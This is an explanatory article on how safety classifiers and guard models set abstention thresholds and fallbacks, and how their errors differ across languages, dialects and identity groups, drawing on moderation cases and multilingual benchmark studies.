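# Should safety classifiers abstain differently across languages, dialects and subgroups?

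## What happens when a safety classifier abstains

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, images or other content for violations of a safety or content policy. Social media companies run these models on posts. Chatbot companies use them to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and in this role they are usually called guard models or guardrails. Many safety classifiers can abstain when confidence in a verdict is too low, and leave the item to a fallback: a human reviewer, another system, or a fixed rule that blocks or allows everything uncertain.

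These models work better in some languages and dialects than in others, and better on text by or about some groups of people. An operator who adds abstention therefore has to decide whether it should work the same way for every language, dialect and group.

### From a score to an action

The classifier takes in an item, sometimes with context such as the earlier turns of a conversation, and typically outputs a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of a violation. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are violations. Many scores are poorly calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all six overconfident.

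A classifier's score leads to an action only once someone sets a threshold. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a family of Polish classifiers, counts any score above 0.5 as a violation. Large platforms often separate scoring from acting on the score. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. An operator with this design can change the thresholds without retraining the model.

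When a classifier uses a single threshold, raising it gives fewer false positives (acceptable items treated as violating) but more false negatives (violating items treated as acceptable). In one false positive, Meta removed a photo posted on Instagram in June 2023 by someone in Pakistan who was dressed as a bride for a pre-wedding event. The caption included "alhamdulillah" ("praise be to God"), and Meta removed the post under its rule on dangerous organisations and individuals. It restored the photo after the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, brought the appeal to its attention. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down, and accepted that they would catch less harmful material as a result.

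Even before anyone tunes them, models differ widely in the trade-off between flagging acceptable items and missing violating ones. Hu asked each model only whether to flag an item. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the acceptable items and missed 8% of the violating ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

A safety classifier that can abstain needs two score thresholds. The system allows items that score below the lower one, say 0.3, and blocks items that score above the upper one, say 0.9. The scores in between form the abstention band. The band need not be centred on 0.5, since its edges should depend on how much harm each kind of error does and how much a review costs. Research papers often use a single confidence threshold instead. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines confidence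 as c = ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to its predicted label. Confidence is zero at p = 0.5, and the classifier abstains whenever c falls below a threshold τ. With τ = 1, it abstains on every score between about 0.12 and 0.88, so a single confidence threshold is equivalent to two score thresholds placed symmetrically around 0.5.

### One post, four fallbacks

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns the kind of post that belongs in an abstention band. In November 2021 an Instagram account devoted to queer narratives in Arabic culture posted a set of pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to demean men they see as effeminate. In the caption, in Arabic and English, the author rejected their use as insults and described the post as an attempt to reclaim them. Meta's policy forbids slurs, except when people use them about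 themselves or in an empowering way, or quote them to condemn them. Suppose a classifier abstains on scores from 0.3 to 0.9 and gives this post 0.6.

Human review can go wrong even when the reviewers know the language, as the real post shows. After users reported it, five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed it in turn. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal. Three of the five wrongly found a violation, and the post was restored only because a Meta employee noticed the removal and escalated it. The Oversight Board suspected that the guidance, which Meta gave its moderators in English, contributed to the errors, and recommended translating it into the dialects of Arabic that they use. Although the post was eventually restored, its author had to go through repeated removals and appeals. Sargeant,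 Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Unequal Uncertainty* that British courts can count delay and extra scrutiny as a disadvantage in their own right, even when the final decision is favourable.

Reviewers are also becoming scarcer. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says Meta aimed to hand AI more than 90% of its review work on certain formats by the end of 2026. Employees told the Guardian in November that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find wrongful removals harder to reverse (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content. The employees could still be right, because that figure is an average and can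 hide worse accuracy in less widely used languages.

The operator could instead pass the post to another system, such as a larger model or one that checks the first verdict. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested such checkers on three guardrails, whose average error rates over 13 security and safety datasets were 31 to 42%. Keeping only the verdicts that a checker rated most likely to be right cut the error to 15%, but the best settings kept only 37.5 to 52% of the verdicts, and the rest still needed a fallback. The checkers' performance also varied sharply between datasets that were not used in their training, which is a reason for caution with a language or dialect that was rare in the second system's training data.

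A system that blocks by default immediately removes the post, along with every other reclaimed slur, quotation and news report in the abstention band. If the post had been plain abuse, the same rule would have protected the men it targeted.

Allowing content by default shifts the burden to the people it harms. Zuckerberg announced a version of this rule, under which Meta would wait for a report before acting on less severe violations. Here the post correctly stays up, but a real insult with the same score also stays up until one of its targets complains. A rule that waits for reports doesn't entirely protect authors either. This post's author told the Oversight Board that homophobic trolls had been mass-reporting the account.

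The classifier is equally uncertain in all four cases, and only the fallback determines who bears the consequences. The Board similarly said of Meta's enforcement as a whole that design choices affect what kinds of mistakes occur and which communities bear them. Sargeant and colleagues call deferring uncertain cases to people "far from a neutral fix".

### Counting decisions and errors

An invented example with round numbers fixes the terms. A classifier with two thresholds processes 1,000 posts, of which 100 violate the policy.

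| | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the classifier | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Abstained | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Allowed by the classifier | 10 | 710 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The decision rate is the share of items that the classifier decides itself, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Among those 800 it makes 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its selective error, the error rate among the items it decides, is therefore 30 in 800, or 3.75%.

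Neither number depends on the fallback, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a selective error of 3.75% whatever the operator does with abstained posts. But the fallback does affect users. If the operator blocks all 200 abstained posts, false positives rise from 20 to 190, more than a fifth of all acceptable posts. If the operator allows them, false negatives rise from 10 to 40, or two in five violating posts. If reviewers check all 200 and err on one in ten, the totals would be 37 false positives and 13 false negatives.

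Hu found that abstaining on the least confident items lowered selective error for every model tested. The size of the reduction depended on how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu pooled all items, so the result does not show how abstaining affects error within any one group.

The research literature uses "coverage" in two senses. In papers on selective prediction, which studies classifiers that can abstain, coverage means the decision rate, and Jones and colleagues use it this way. In papers on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single label, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, uses both senses in one passage. The terms "decision rate" and "set coverage" distinguish them. The two can differ widely. A conformal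 classifier with 90% set coverage might return both labels, "violating" and "acceptable", for 40% of items. Those sets always contain the true label but leave the item undecided, so the decision rate is at most 60%.

### Guard models with a middle label

Some guard models have a label between safe and unsafe. An early example, Aegis-Guard, was trained on data that included a "needs caution" class. *ExpGuard* (2026) recounts that it came in a Defensive version, which counted this class as unsafe, and a Permissive version, which counted it as safe. The choice of version therefore determined whether such content was blocked or allowed by default.

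A current example is Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which supports 119 languages and dialects. It labels each prompt or response safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context, or on which different applications may disagree. By that definition, the label describes the content and the policy, and the model may apply it with full confidence. However, to produce the label, the team trained pairs of models, one leaning towards "safe" and the other towards "unsafe", used them to annotate data they had not been trained on, and marked as controversial the items on which the two conflicted. An item can therefore get the label because people would disagree about it, or because it lies close to a boundary between safe and unsafe that the models learned badly.

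The "controversial" label becomes an abstention only if the operator sends the item to a fallback. The report tests the two automatic fallbacks. Strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. On RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of prompts, the largest model's F1 (a score out of 100 that drops with both missed harmful items and false alarms) fell from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode for English, from 88.9 to 77.4 for Spanish, from 88.4 to 43.5 for Arabic, and from 83.9 to 43.9 for a pool of thirty other languages.

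Moving from strict to loose mode cannot create false alarms, so the whole drop in score comes from harmful prompts that had the middle label and now pass. It follows from the scores that the model put more than half of the harmful Arabic prompts in the middle class, against at most about 40% of the harmful English ones. An operator who chose loose mode after checking only English would have let through a much larger share of harmful prompts in Arabic than in English. This result comes from one benchmark, however, and when the team classified chatbot responses instead of prompts, the scores in the two modes stayed within two points of each other in every language reported.

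A middle score is ambiguous in the same way as a middle label. *Bielik Guard* trained its classifiers on the percentage of annotators who objected to each text, so a score near 0.5 is meant to show that people disagree. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) found that its guard models, which grade images and text on five ordered safety levels, mostly confused neighbouring levels, which human judges also had trouble telling apart. In a language with little training data, though, a score of 0.5 may reflect only that shortage. Thirteen languages make up about 94% of Qwen3Guard's training data, and all the others share the remaining 6%.

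### Which groups

A group here is a set of items that share one of four things, the simplest of which is language. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced systems that support the languages spoken by 98% of people online, but this is not evidence that the systems are accurate in each of those languages. The company had previously covered about 80 languages.

Dialects divide a language further, and a classifier that does well on standard Arabic may misjudge a regional insult. For this reason, *SalamahBench* (2026) evaluates the safety of Arabic language models dialect by dialect. A group can also consist of items that mention a certain identity, whoever wrote them. In the toxicity dataset that Jones and colleagues used, the groups were defined by whether a comment mentioned Christianity. Other groups consist of items whose writers share a characteristic, such as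 sexual orientation or ethnicity, which the text often does not reveal and the platform often does not know.

The post with the reclaimed slurs falls under all four headings because it was in Arabic and English, used Arabic slang, was about effeminate men, and came from a queer account. A classifier could work well for Arabic as a whole and still fail on nearly every post like this.

### Two meanings of "abstain differently"

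Suppose that 10% of English posts and 40% of posts in Moroccan Arabic score between 0.3 and 0.9. If the operator uses those two thresholds for both languages, the classifier abstains four times as often on Moroccan Arabic. It abstains differently in outcome, even though the rule is the same. If the fallback is to block, it blocks 40% of posts in Moroccan Arabic and 10% of English posts.

"Abstaining differently" can also mean using different thresholds for different groups. An operator might narrow the band for Moroccan Arabic until the classifier abstains on only 10% of posts in that dialect as well, which lets it decide more posts on weaker evidence. Or the operator might widen the band and accept an abstention rate above 40%, because the classifier makes too many mistakes in that dialect even when its scores are extreme.

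Equal treatment in moderation can mean equal thresholds or equal abstention rates, and a classifier generally can't provide both when its scores are distributed differently across groups. Sargeant and colleagues argue that under the UK's Equality Act, a single neutral threshold may be indirect discrimination if it sends a protected group to review more often. They also argue that treating people explicitly by group may be direct discrimination, for which the Act allows almost no justification.

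The operator of a safety classifier must either use the same pair of thresholds for every language, dialect and subgroup and accept the resulting abstention rates, or set thresholds separately for each group. Either way, someone must also decide which fallback receives the abstained items and whether the fallback should differ between groups.

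## Choosing the groups and measuring the classifier on each

An operator uses groups both to measure a classifier and to set its thresholds. Measuring it on Moroccan Arabic requires only a labelled sample in which people have marked the Moroccan Arabic posts. Giving Moroccan Arabic its own thresholds is harder, because the system must automatically recognise every such post as it arrives. Some groups worth measuring therefore can't have their own thresholds.

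A group is worth measuring if the classifier is likely to make different errors on it and particular people would bear the consequences. Reasons to expect different errors include sparse training data, non-standard spelling, and names for the group that appeared mostly in abusive training examples. Groups overlap, but it is better to measure each one as a whole first and to cross two only where there is a specific worry, such as reclaimed slurs in Arabic. Crossing all of them is a mistake because twenty languages and eight identities make 160 combinations, most with very few examples.

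Dialect boundaries are unclear even to native speakers. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), volunteers labeled the language of web text, mostly in their own languages. Of the 2,043 lines that received two different labels, 1,218 were labeled as two different kinds of Arabic. A dialect group therefore needs a written definition that two annotators would apply in the same way.

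How to identify a group's items depends on the kind of group. For mentioned identities, the obvious method is a word list, but it misses indirect and novel names. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, reviewed a sample of hateful texts that five commercial services had let through, and attributed 8 to 15% of each service's misses to a paraphrased name for the target. A word list would probably leave many of the same texts out of the group. When a group is defined by the author's identity, guessing membership from the text means making a sensitive inference about every user. An operator can still measure the classifier on that group by using posts from volunteers who report their own identity.

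### Identifying the language

The usual tool for grouping text by language is a language identifier, a small model that gives each language a probability. GlotLID, an open identifier, covers more than 2,000 languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested it and seven others on web text in 109 languages and varieties. GlotLID reached an F1 of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences, averaged over the languages it covers, but only 68.6 on web text. The best of the eight tools reached 79.3 on web text, though it covers fewer languages and was scored only on those. The test slightly overstates the performance of all eight, because the team had removed lines of fewer than ten characters.

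Language identifiers also do worse on informal text. In *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), Ojo, Kamel and Adelani found that ConLID, which was designed to handle unfamiliar kinds of text, fell from 94.1 on clean sentences to 59.2 on tweets. GlotLID fell from 93.3 to 71.8.

The language of short text is even harder to identify. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) report in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* that GlotLID gives the right language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. They trained a similar identifier for 125 languages on single words as well as sentences, which raised the average for words to 0.50 and barely changed it for sentences.

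Many people mix two languages in one sentence. Ojo and colleagues took each tool's two most probable languages and counted how often both were right. The best result for any language pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. For English mixed with Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam or Chinese, no tool exceeded 1%. The tools often found one of the two languages, usually a dominant one such as English. Radoła and colleagues did better by combining their retrained identifier with a word-by-word method. On their development data, the combination identified exactly the right languages for 39% of mixed sentences and 96% of single-language ones.

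Automatic tools tend to mistake varieties close to a big language for that language. CommonLID used one to filter stray English out of its data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin because the tool mistook too much of it for English. A moderation system with the same fault would apply its English thresholds to Nigerian Pidgin.

Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID labelled the English line "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Suppose the safety classifier gives this line a score of 0.2, and the operator has set a wider abstention band for Norwegian than for English because it has few labelled Norwegian posts. The wrong label could then make the classifier abstain on a line it would have decided under the English band.

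| Thresholds applied | Allow below | Block above | Result for a score of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (correct) | 0.3 | 0.9 | Allowed |
| Norwegian (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.95 | Abstains, then goes to the fallback |

If the fallback is to block, a harmless greeting is lost when the identifier gets its language wrong. An error can also let a threat through. If a Norwegian threat scores 0.2 and the identifier mistakes it for English, the system allows it without the review that the operator had planned.

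Rare language-identification errors add up when one language has many more messages than another. Suppose a platform receives a million English messages and 2,000 Norwegian ones, and the identifier labels 0.1% of the English messages as Norwegian. The Norwegian thresholds then apply to 1,000 English messages, which make up a third of all the messages under those thresholds. The rate is realistic, since Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 0.1% for GlotLID over 76 widely supported languages, the lowest of the seven tools they compared.

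An operator can reduce the harm from misidentified languages by considering the account's usual language and by giving text of uncertain or mixed language its own group and thresholds. It also helps to compute error rates by the test items' true language, to see which speakers the errors affect, and again by the language the identifier assigns, to see how the thresholds will perform on the items they are applied to.

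### Gaps between languages

Some of the largest measured gaps concern African languages. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from questions that 155 professionals in six African countries, among them health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to probe chatbots on sensitive subjects. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should answer in that country. Two other language models then wrote conversations in which the chatbot kept or broke the rules. The team machine-translated rules and conversations into ten African languages and kept 2,307 test items, alongside 2,449 in English. They asked eight guard models and seven general-purpose models whether the chatbot had broken the rules. These are the F1 scores of the guard models and of the best general-purpose model:

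| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| NeMoGuard | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general-purpose) | 98 | 83 | 81 |

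Only the two gpt-oss-safeguard models and DynaGuard are built to apply an operator's own rules. The other guard models have fixed categories of harm, which helps explain their low scores even in English. It is more informative to compare each model's scores across its row, and every model except PolyGuard did worse outside English. When the rules were translated as well as the conversation, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 30 points, while DynaGuard gained seven. Operators who can choose the language of their rules should therefore test both options.

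The ten languages also differ from one another. With everything translated, the models misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations, 32% of the Zulu, 42% of the Luganda and 44% of the Nyanja. But the Nyanja figure is based on 39 conversations, and a model that gets 17 of them wrong has an error rate of 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 59%. Averaging over several models doesn't narrow this interval much, since they all judged the same 39 conversations.

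These results fit the usual expectation that safety systems work best in English, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found many exceptions in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They measured how reliably chatbots refuse harmful requests without a separate classifier. They tested 16 chat models at various randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and gave each configuration 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages. Twenty-two configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

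The team found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, so a failure to understand the Bengali probably doesn't explain why those responses were harmless. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, but this group included eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok.

Configurations of one model are not independent, so 22 of 61 overstates how many separate systems show the pattern. The study also counted only unsafe answers, so it can't show whether a chatbot that refuses more in Bengali is simply safer there or also refuses harmless requests more often. The practical lesson for someone who runs a classifier is to measure English like any other language. In the test by Abdullahi and colleagues, PolyGuard and CultureGuard, two guard models trained for many languages, also missed a larger share of violations in English than in any other language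 tested.

### Gaps between dialects

Large language models are increasingly used to moderate content, so it matters whether they rate the same sentence alike in different dialects. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, converted English sentences into 60 varieties of ten languages and had five models rate each version from 1 (neutral) to 5 (threats or severe hate speech). GPT-4.1's rating of a dialect version typically differed from its rating of the standard version by about 0.4 points, but its ratings differed from those of human annotators by about 1.7 points. A classifier can therefore rate dialects similarly and still be wrong in all of them, so a small gap between groups does not show that it is accurate.

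Differences between languages were larger. All five models tended to rate toxic English sentences as less toxic after translation, most of all in Kurdish and in Sotho, a language of southern Africa. GPT-4.1 rarely raised its rating of harmless sentences after translation, but Qwen2.5-7B did so for up to 59% of them in Sotho. If Qwen were the moderator, Sotho speakers would face more missed abuse and more false alarms, and moving a single threshold could not fix both.

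African American English is the dialect with the longest research record. In 2017, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues showed that language identifiers do worse on non-standard English in social media posts. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues documented racial bias in hate speech detection, where markers of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than markers of white-aligned English were. A language identifier could therefore get the language of a post in this dialect wrong, and a classifier could then wrongly label the post as hate speech.

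Hartmann and colleagues still found the problem when they tested five commercial services in 2024. They reviewed a sample of false positives by hand and attributed 5 to 7% of them to dialect, including African American English, for four of the services, and 1% for Google's. These are shares of all false positives, so they don't measure how often the services flag posts written in a dialect.

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) report error rates for each dialect. They used grammatical rules to rewrite texts from nine disinformation datasets into 50 English dialects, including several varieties of African American English, and ran 16 detectors on the results. Detectors trained on standard English mostly lost only 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1 on human-written text, and lost none on AI-written text. But when a test mixed human-written and AI-written text, two detectors that had seemed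 reliable, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, missed 27 and 29 percentage points more of the disinformation in dialect than in standard English.

Training on dialect text raised RoBERTa's F1 from 87.3 to 97.1, but across the detectors as a group it shifted the harm from missed disinformation to false alarms. Before retraining, the average detector missed more human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects than in standard English. After training on dialect alone, it produced more false alarms in 43 dialects, and after training on standard English and dialect together, in all 50. One older detector, dEFEND, accounted for much of that last increase.

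Over the whole study, dialect caused 27,020 false alarms and 4,169 misses. The detector was more than 95% confident in most of these errors, so a confidence threshold would not have caught them. Some general-purpose language models that had no training for the task returned no verdict on up to 98% of the dialect texts, even though nobody had chosen a threshold for abstaining.

### Gaps between the people a text is about

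Hartmann and colleagues also provide the fullest comparison by target group. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective, a free service from a Google subsidiary. The texts, half hateful and half acceptable, came from four datasets and concerned eight groups.

Google's service gave the most extreme result. On 400 texts about Jewish people, half hateful and half acceptable, it predicted hate speech in 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones.

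To test whether the words for a group affected the score, the team swapped them and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Replacing the majority term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Under the correct English thresholds in the Norwegian example, a shift of that size would move a harmless sentence from 0.2, in the "allow" range, to 0.44, in the abstention band. The likely cause is the training data. In one of the four datasets, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minorities as hate speech, and a model trained on such data learns to treat those words as evidence of hate speech.

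The same services missed much of the hate speech that avoids slurs and names. On a dataset of implicit hate speech, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random hateful text above a random acceptable one, was about 83%, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts but raised more false alarms. A high error rate combined with a good AUC suggests a badly placed threshold, which the operator can move. Moving the threshold doesn't help when the AUC is also poor, as with Google's 49% for texts about Jewish people in that dataset, because the scores then separate hateful from acceptable texts no better than chance.

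Those tests are two years old, so the services may have changed, and newer models have surpassed most of the other models discussed here. The figures are a good reason to measure one's own classifier, but they can't replace that measurement.

### What can distort a comparison

Most multilingual test sets are translations, and translation errors can look like classifier errors. Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model to separate the possible causes of an unsafe answer. It gives the probability that chatbot *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* as

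P(safe) = σ(αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The first bracket describes the chatbot: θ is its general safety and δ its adjustment for the language. The second describes the task: β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ the general difficulty of the language, and τ whatever extra difficulty this request has in this language. The factor α captures how sharply the request separates safer chatbots from less safe ones. A large τ marks an item that someone should inspect.

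Native speakers then rated 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, or 11% in all, although the dataset's makers had described the translations as native. In one case, a request about stealing a car had become a question about warming it up. Such errors ruin individual items, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it doesn't account for the gaps as a whole.

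To filter out bad translations, Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every item whose automatic quality score was too low, which cut the Igbo test set from 388 items to 98 and removed an eleventh language, Tumbuka, completely. The remaining Igbo items are those that translate well, and they probably resemble real Igbo messages even less than the full set did. Translated sentences also lack the slang, misspellings and switches between languages that people use online.

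Rewriting by rule has similar limits. The rules used by Lucas and colleagues cover grammar but leave out most vocabulary, spelling and context. Native speakers accepted more than 95% of the output in an earlier validation, but the examples include "Our democracys are", which few people would write. Lucas and colleagues regard the gaps they measured as a lower bound, since real dialect differs from the standard in more ways than the rules cover. But the measured gaps could also be too large, if the rules combine features that no speaker would combine. Nobody has yet collected disinformation that people wrote in these dialects, so we don't know which way the bias runs.

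Labels and policies may not apply in another culture, even when the text is translated well. Among 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of τ, native speakers identified a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. The original labels also contain mistakes. When Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of Perspective's supposed false positives, they considered 13% hateful and were unsure about another 11%.

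Wrong labels can hide a gap between groups as well as create one. If annotators misread reclaimed slurs the same way the classifier does, its false positives count as correct decisions and the measured gap disappears. Annotators should therefore include people who speak the dialect or belong to the community being measured, and they should apply the policy the operator actually enforces.

A single F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are mostly false alarms or missed violations, which is the distinction that matters most for setting thresholds. On one dataset in the test by Hartmann and colleagues, Google and Microsoft had similar F1 scores, 63.4 and 62.7. But Google flagged 50% of the acceptable texts and missed 22% of the hateful ones, while Microsoft flagged 32% and missed 42%. CultureGuard's F1 fell from 87 in English to 67 when everything was in an African language, but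 it missed a larger share of violations in English, so the fall must come from false alarms.

F1 also depends on how common violations are. A classifier that flags 10% of acceptable items and misses 20% of violating ones has an F1 of 84 if half the items are violations, but 59 if one in ten is. A classifier's F1 can therefore differ between two languages with different shares of violating items, even if its error rates are the same in both.

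### The table to have before setting thresholds

The remedy is a table with one row per group and separate columns for the two kinds of error, each with its interval. The figures below are invented. They describe a classifier with a single threshold and no abstention, so every item gets a verdict.

| Group | Known when an item arrives? | Acceptable items tested | False positives (95% interval) | Violating items tested | False negatives (95% interval) | Source of test text |
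|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes, except in very short text | 2,000 | 4% (3–5%) | 500 | 12% (9–15%) | Platform sample |
| African American English | No | 400 | 11% (8–14%) | 100 | 14% (9–22%) | Posts from volunteers |
| Moroccan Arabic | Partly | 400 | 12% (9–16%) | 150 | 30% (23–38%) | Platform sample |
| Mixed or uncertain language | Yes, from the identifier's output | 300 | 11% (8–15%) | 100 | 28% (20–37%) | Platform sample |
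| English posts that mention gay people | Mostly, from a word list | 400 | 18% (15–22%) | 150 | 10% (6–16%) | Platform sample |
| Luganda | Partly | 40 | 15% (7–29%) | 20 | 40% (22–61%) | Translated |

The test counts are in two columns because a random sample rarely contains enough violations. If 1% of posts break the policy, 2,000 random posts yield about 20 violations, so the operator has to look for more among user reports and high-scoring posts. That search favours violations that were already reported or scored highly, so the measured share of misses will be too low unless the operator corrects it using a random sample of allowed posts.

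The groups need different remedies. For posts that mention gay people, false positives are far above the English level but misses are not, which suggests that the scores run too high and that a higher threshold might help. Moroccan Arabic has more of both errors than English, so moving a single threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. African American English also has too many false positives, but the system can't recognise the dialect in incoming text, so any remedy has to change either the classifier itself or the thresholds for all English. The Luganda estimates are too uncertain to justify a separate threshold.

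The operator should keep each test item's score along with its label and group. The table gives the errors at only one threshold, and the operator needs the scores to see whether those errors cluster in the middle of the score range, where abstention would catch them.

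## Testing whether abstention helps each group

Abstention helps a group only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong about that group's items. An operator can test this with the labelled items and scores it saved when measuring each group.

### Drawing the curves

The operator converts each score to a confidence and starts with a threshold low enough that the classifier decides every test item. The operator then raises the threshold gradually and, at each level, records each group's decision rate (the share of its items that the classifier still decides) and the error rate on those items. Plotting each group's error rate against the decision rate for all traffic shows how a shared threshold would affect each group. Plotting it against the group's own decision rate shows whether the group's errors have lower confidence than its correct decisions, which matters if the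 group might get its own threshold.

The operator needs both numbers. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model that defers uncertain cases, points out that a guard model can have a low selective error by deciding only a few easy cases. Separate curves for acceptable and violating items also help, because abstention may remove most of a group's false positives without reducing its missed violations, and a single curve would hide this.

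The curves get noisier as the classifier decides fewer items. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026), a study of abstention in image classifiers, reports a group's error only where the classifier still decides at least 25 of that group's items. Under that rule, we could not report an error for the 60 Luganda items in the earlier table at a decision rate of 40%, because the classifier would decide only 24 of them.

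### The 2020 finding

In 2020, Jones and colleagues ran this test on five datasets. In each one, a misleading feature often appears with one of the labels, so a model can learn to use it as a shortcut. They grouped examples by this feature and the true label. The online comments in CivilComments, for example, form four groups: toxic and non-toxic comments that do or don't mention Christianity. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model never abstains.

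| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung or not | Medical device in the X-ray | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Rises in places, falls in others |
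| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate logically | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, so an operator who looked only at the average would have seen nothing wrong. In CelebA, the model did worst on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. The more confident the model was about a photo of a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong.

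Even in MultiNLI, where abstention helped every group, it helped the worst group least. Abstaining on half of all items raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. As a result, the worst group's error rate went from one and a half times the next-worst group's to five times.

### Why some errors survive

To explain these curves, Jones and colleagues combined confidence and correctness in one number, the margin. An item's margin equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold τ, the model is right on the items with margins of τ or more, wrong on those at −τ or below, and abstains on everything between. If F(x) is the share of a group's items with margins below x, accuracy on the decided items is

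A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Suppose the margins in three groups are normally distributed with different means and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is τ = 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy without abstention | Decided correctly | Decided wrongly | Decision rate | Accuracy on decided items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50.0% | 2.3% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 38% | 82% |
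| −0.25 | 40% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention removes the middle of each distribution and keeps the two tails. When the mean is 1, the tail of confident errors is tiny. When the mean is −0.25, that tail is more than twice as large as the tail of confident correct answers, so abstaining lowers accuracy on the items the model still decides. Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this result for symmetric distributions that satisfy a technical condition, as normal distributions do. Accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if the model is right on at least half of a group's items, and falls steadily otherwise.

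A classifier rarely misclassifies most texts in a language, but it can easily misclassify most violations of a certain kind. Perspective, for example, missed three-quarters of the implicit hate speech that Hartmann and colleagues tested it on. If its margins on those texts had roughly this shape, a confidence threshold would have raised the share of misses among the hateful texts it still classified.

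### What "magnify" is measured against

The title of the 2020 paper says that abstention can magnify disparities. Whether it does so here depends on how disparity is measured. With abstention, the accuracy gap between the groups with means of 1 and 0.5 shrinks slightly, from 15.0 to 13.4 points, but the ratio of their error rates more than doubles, from 1.9 to 4.1.

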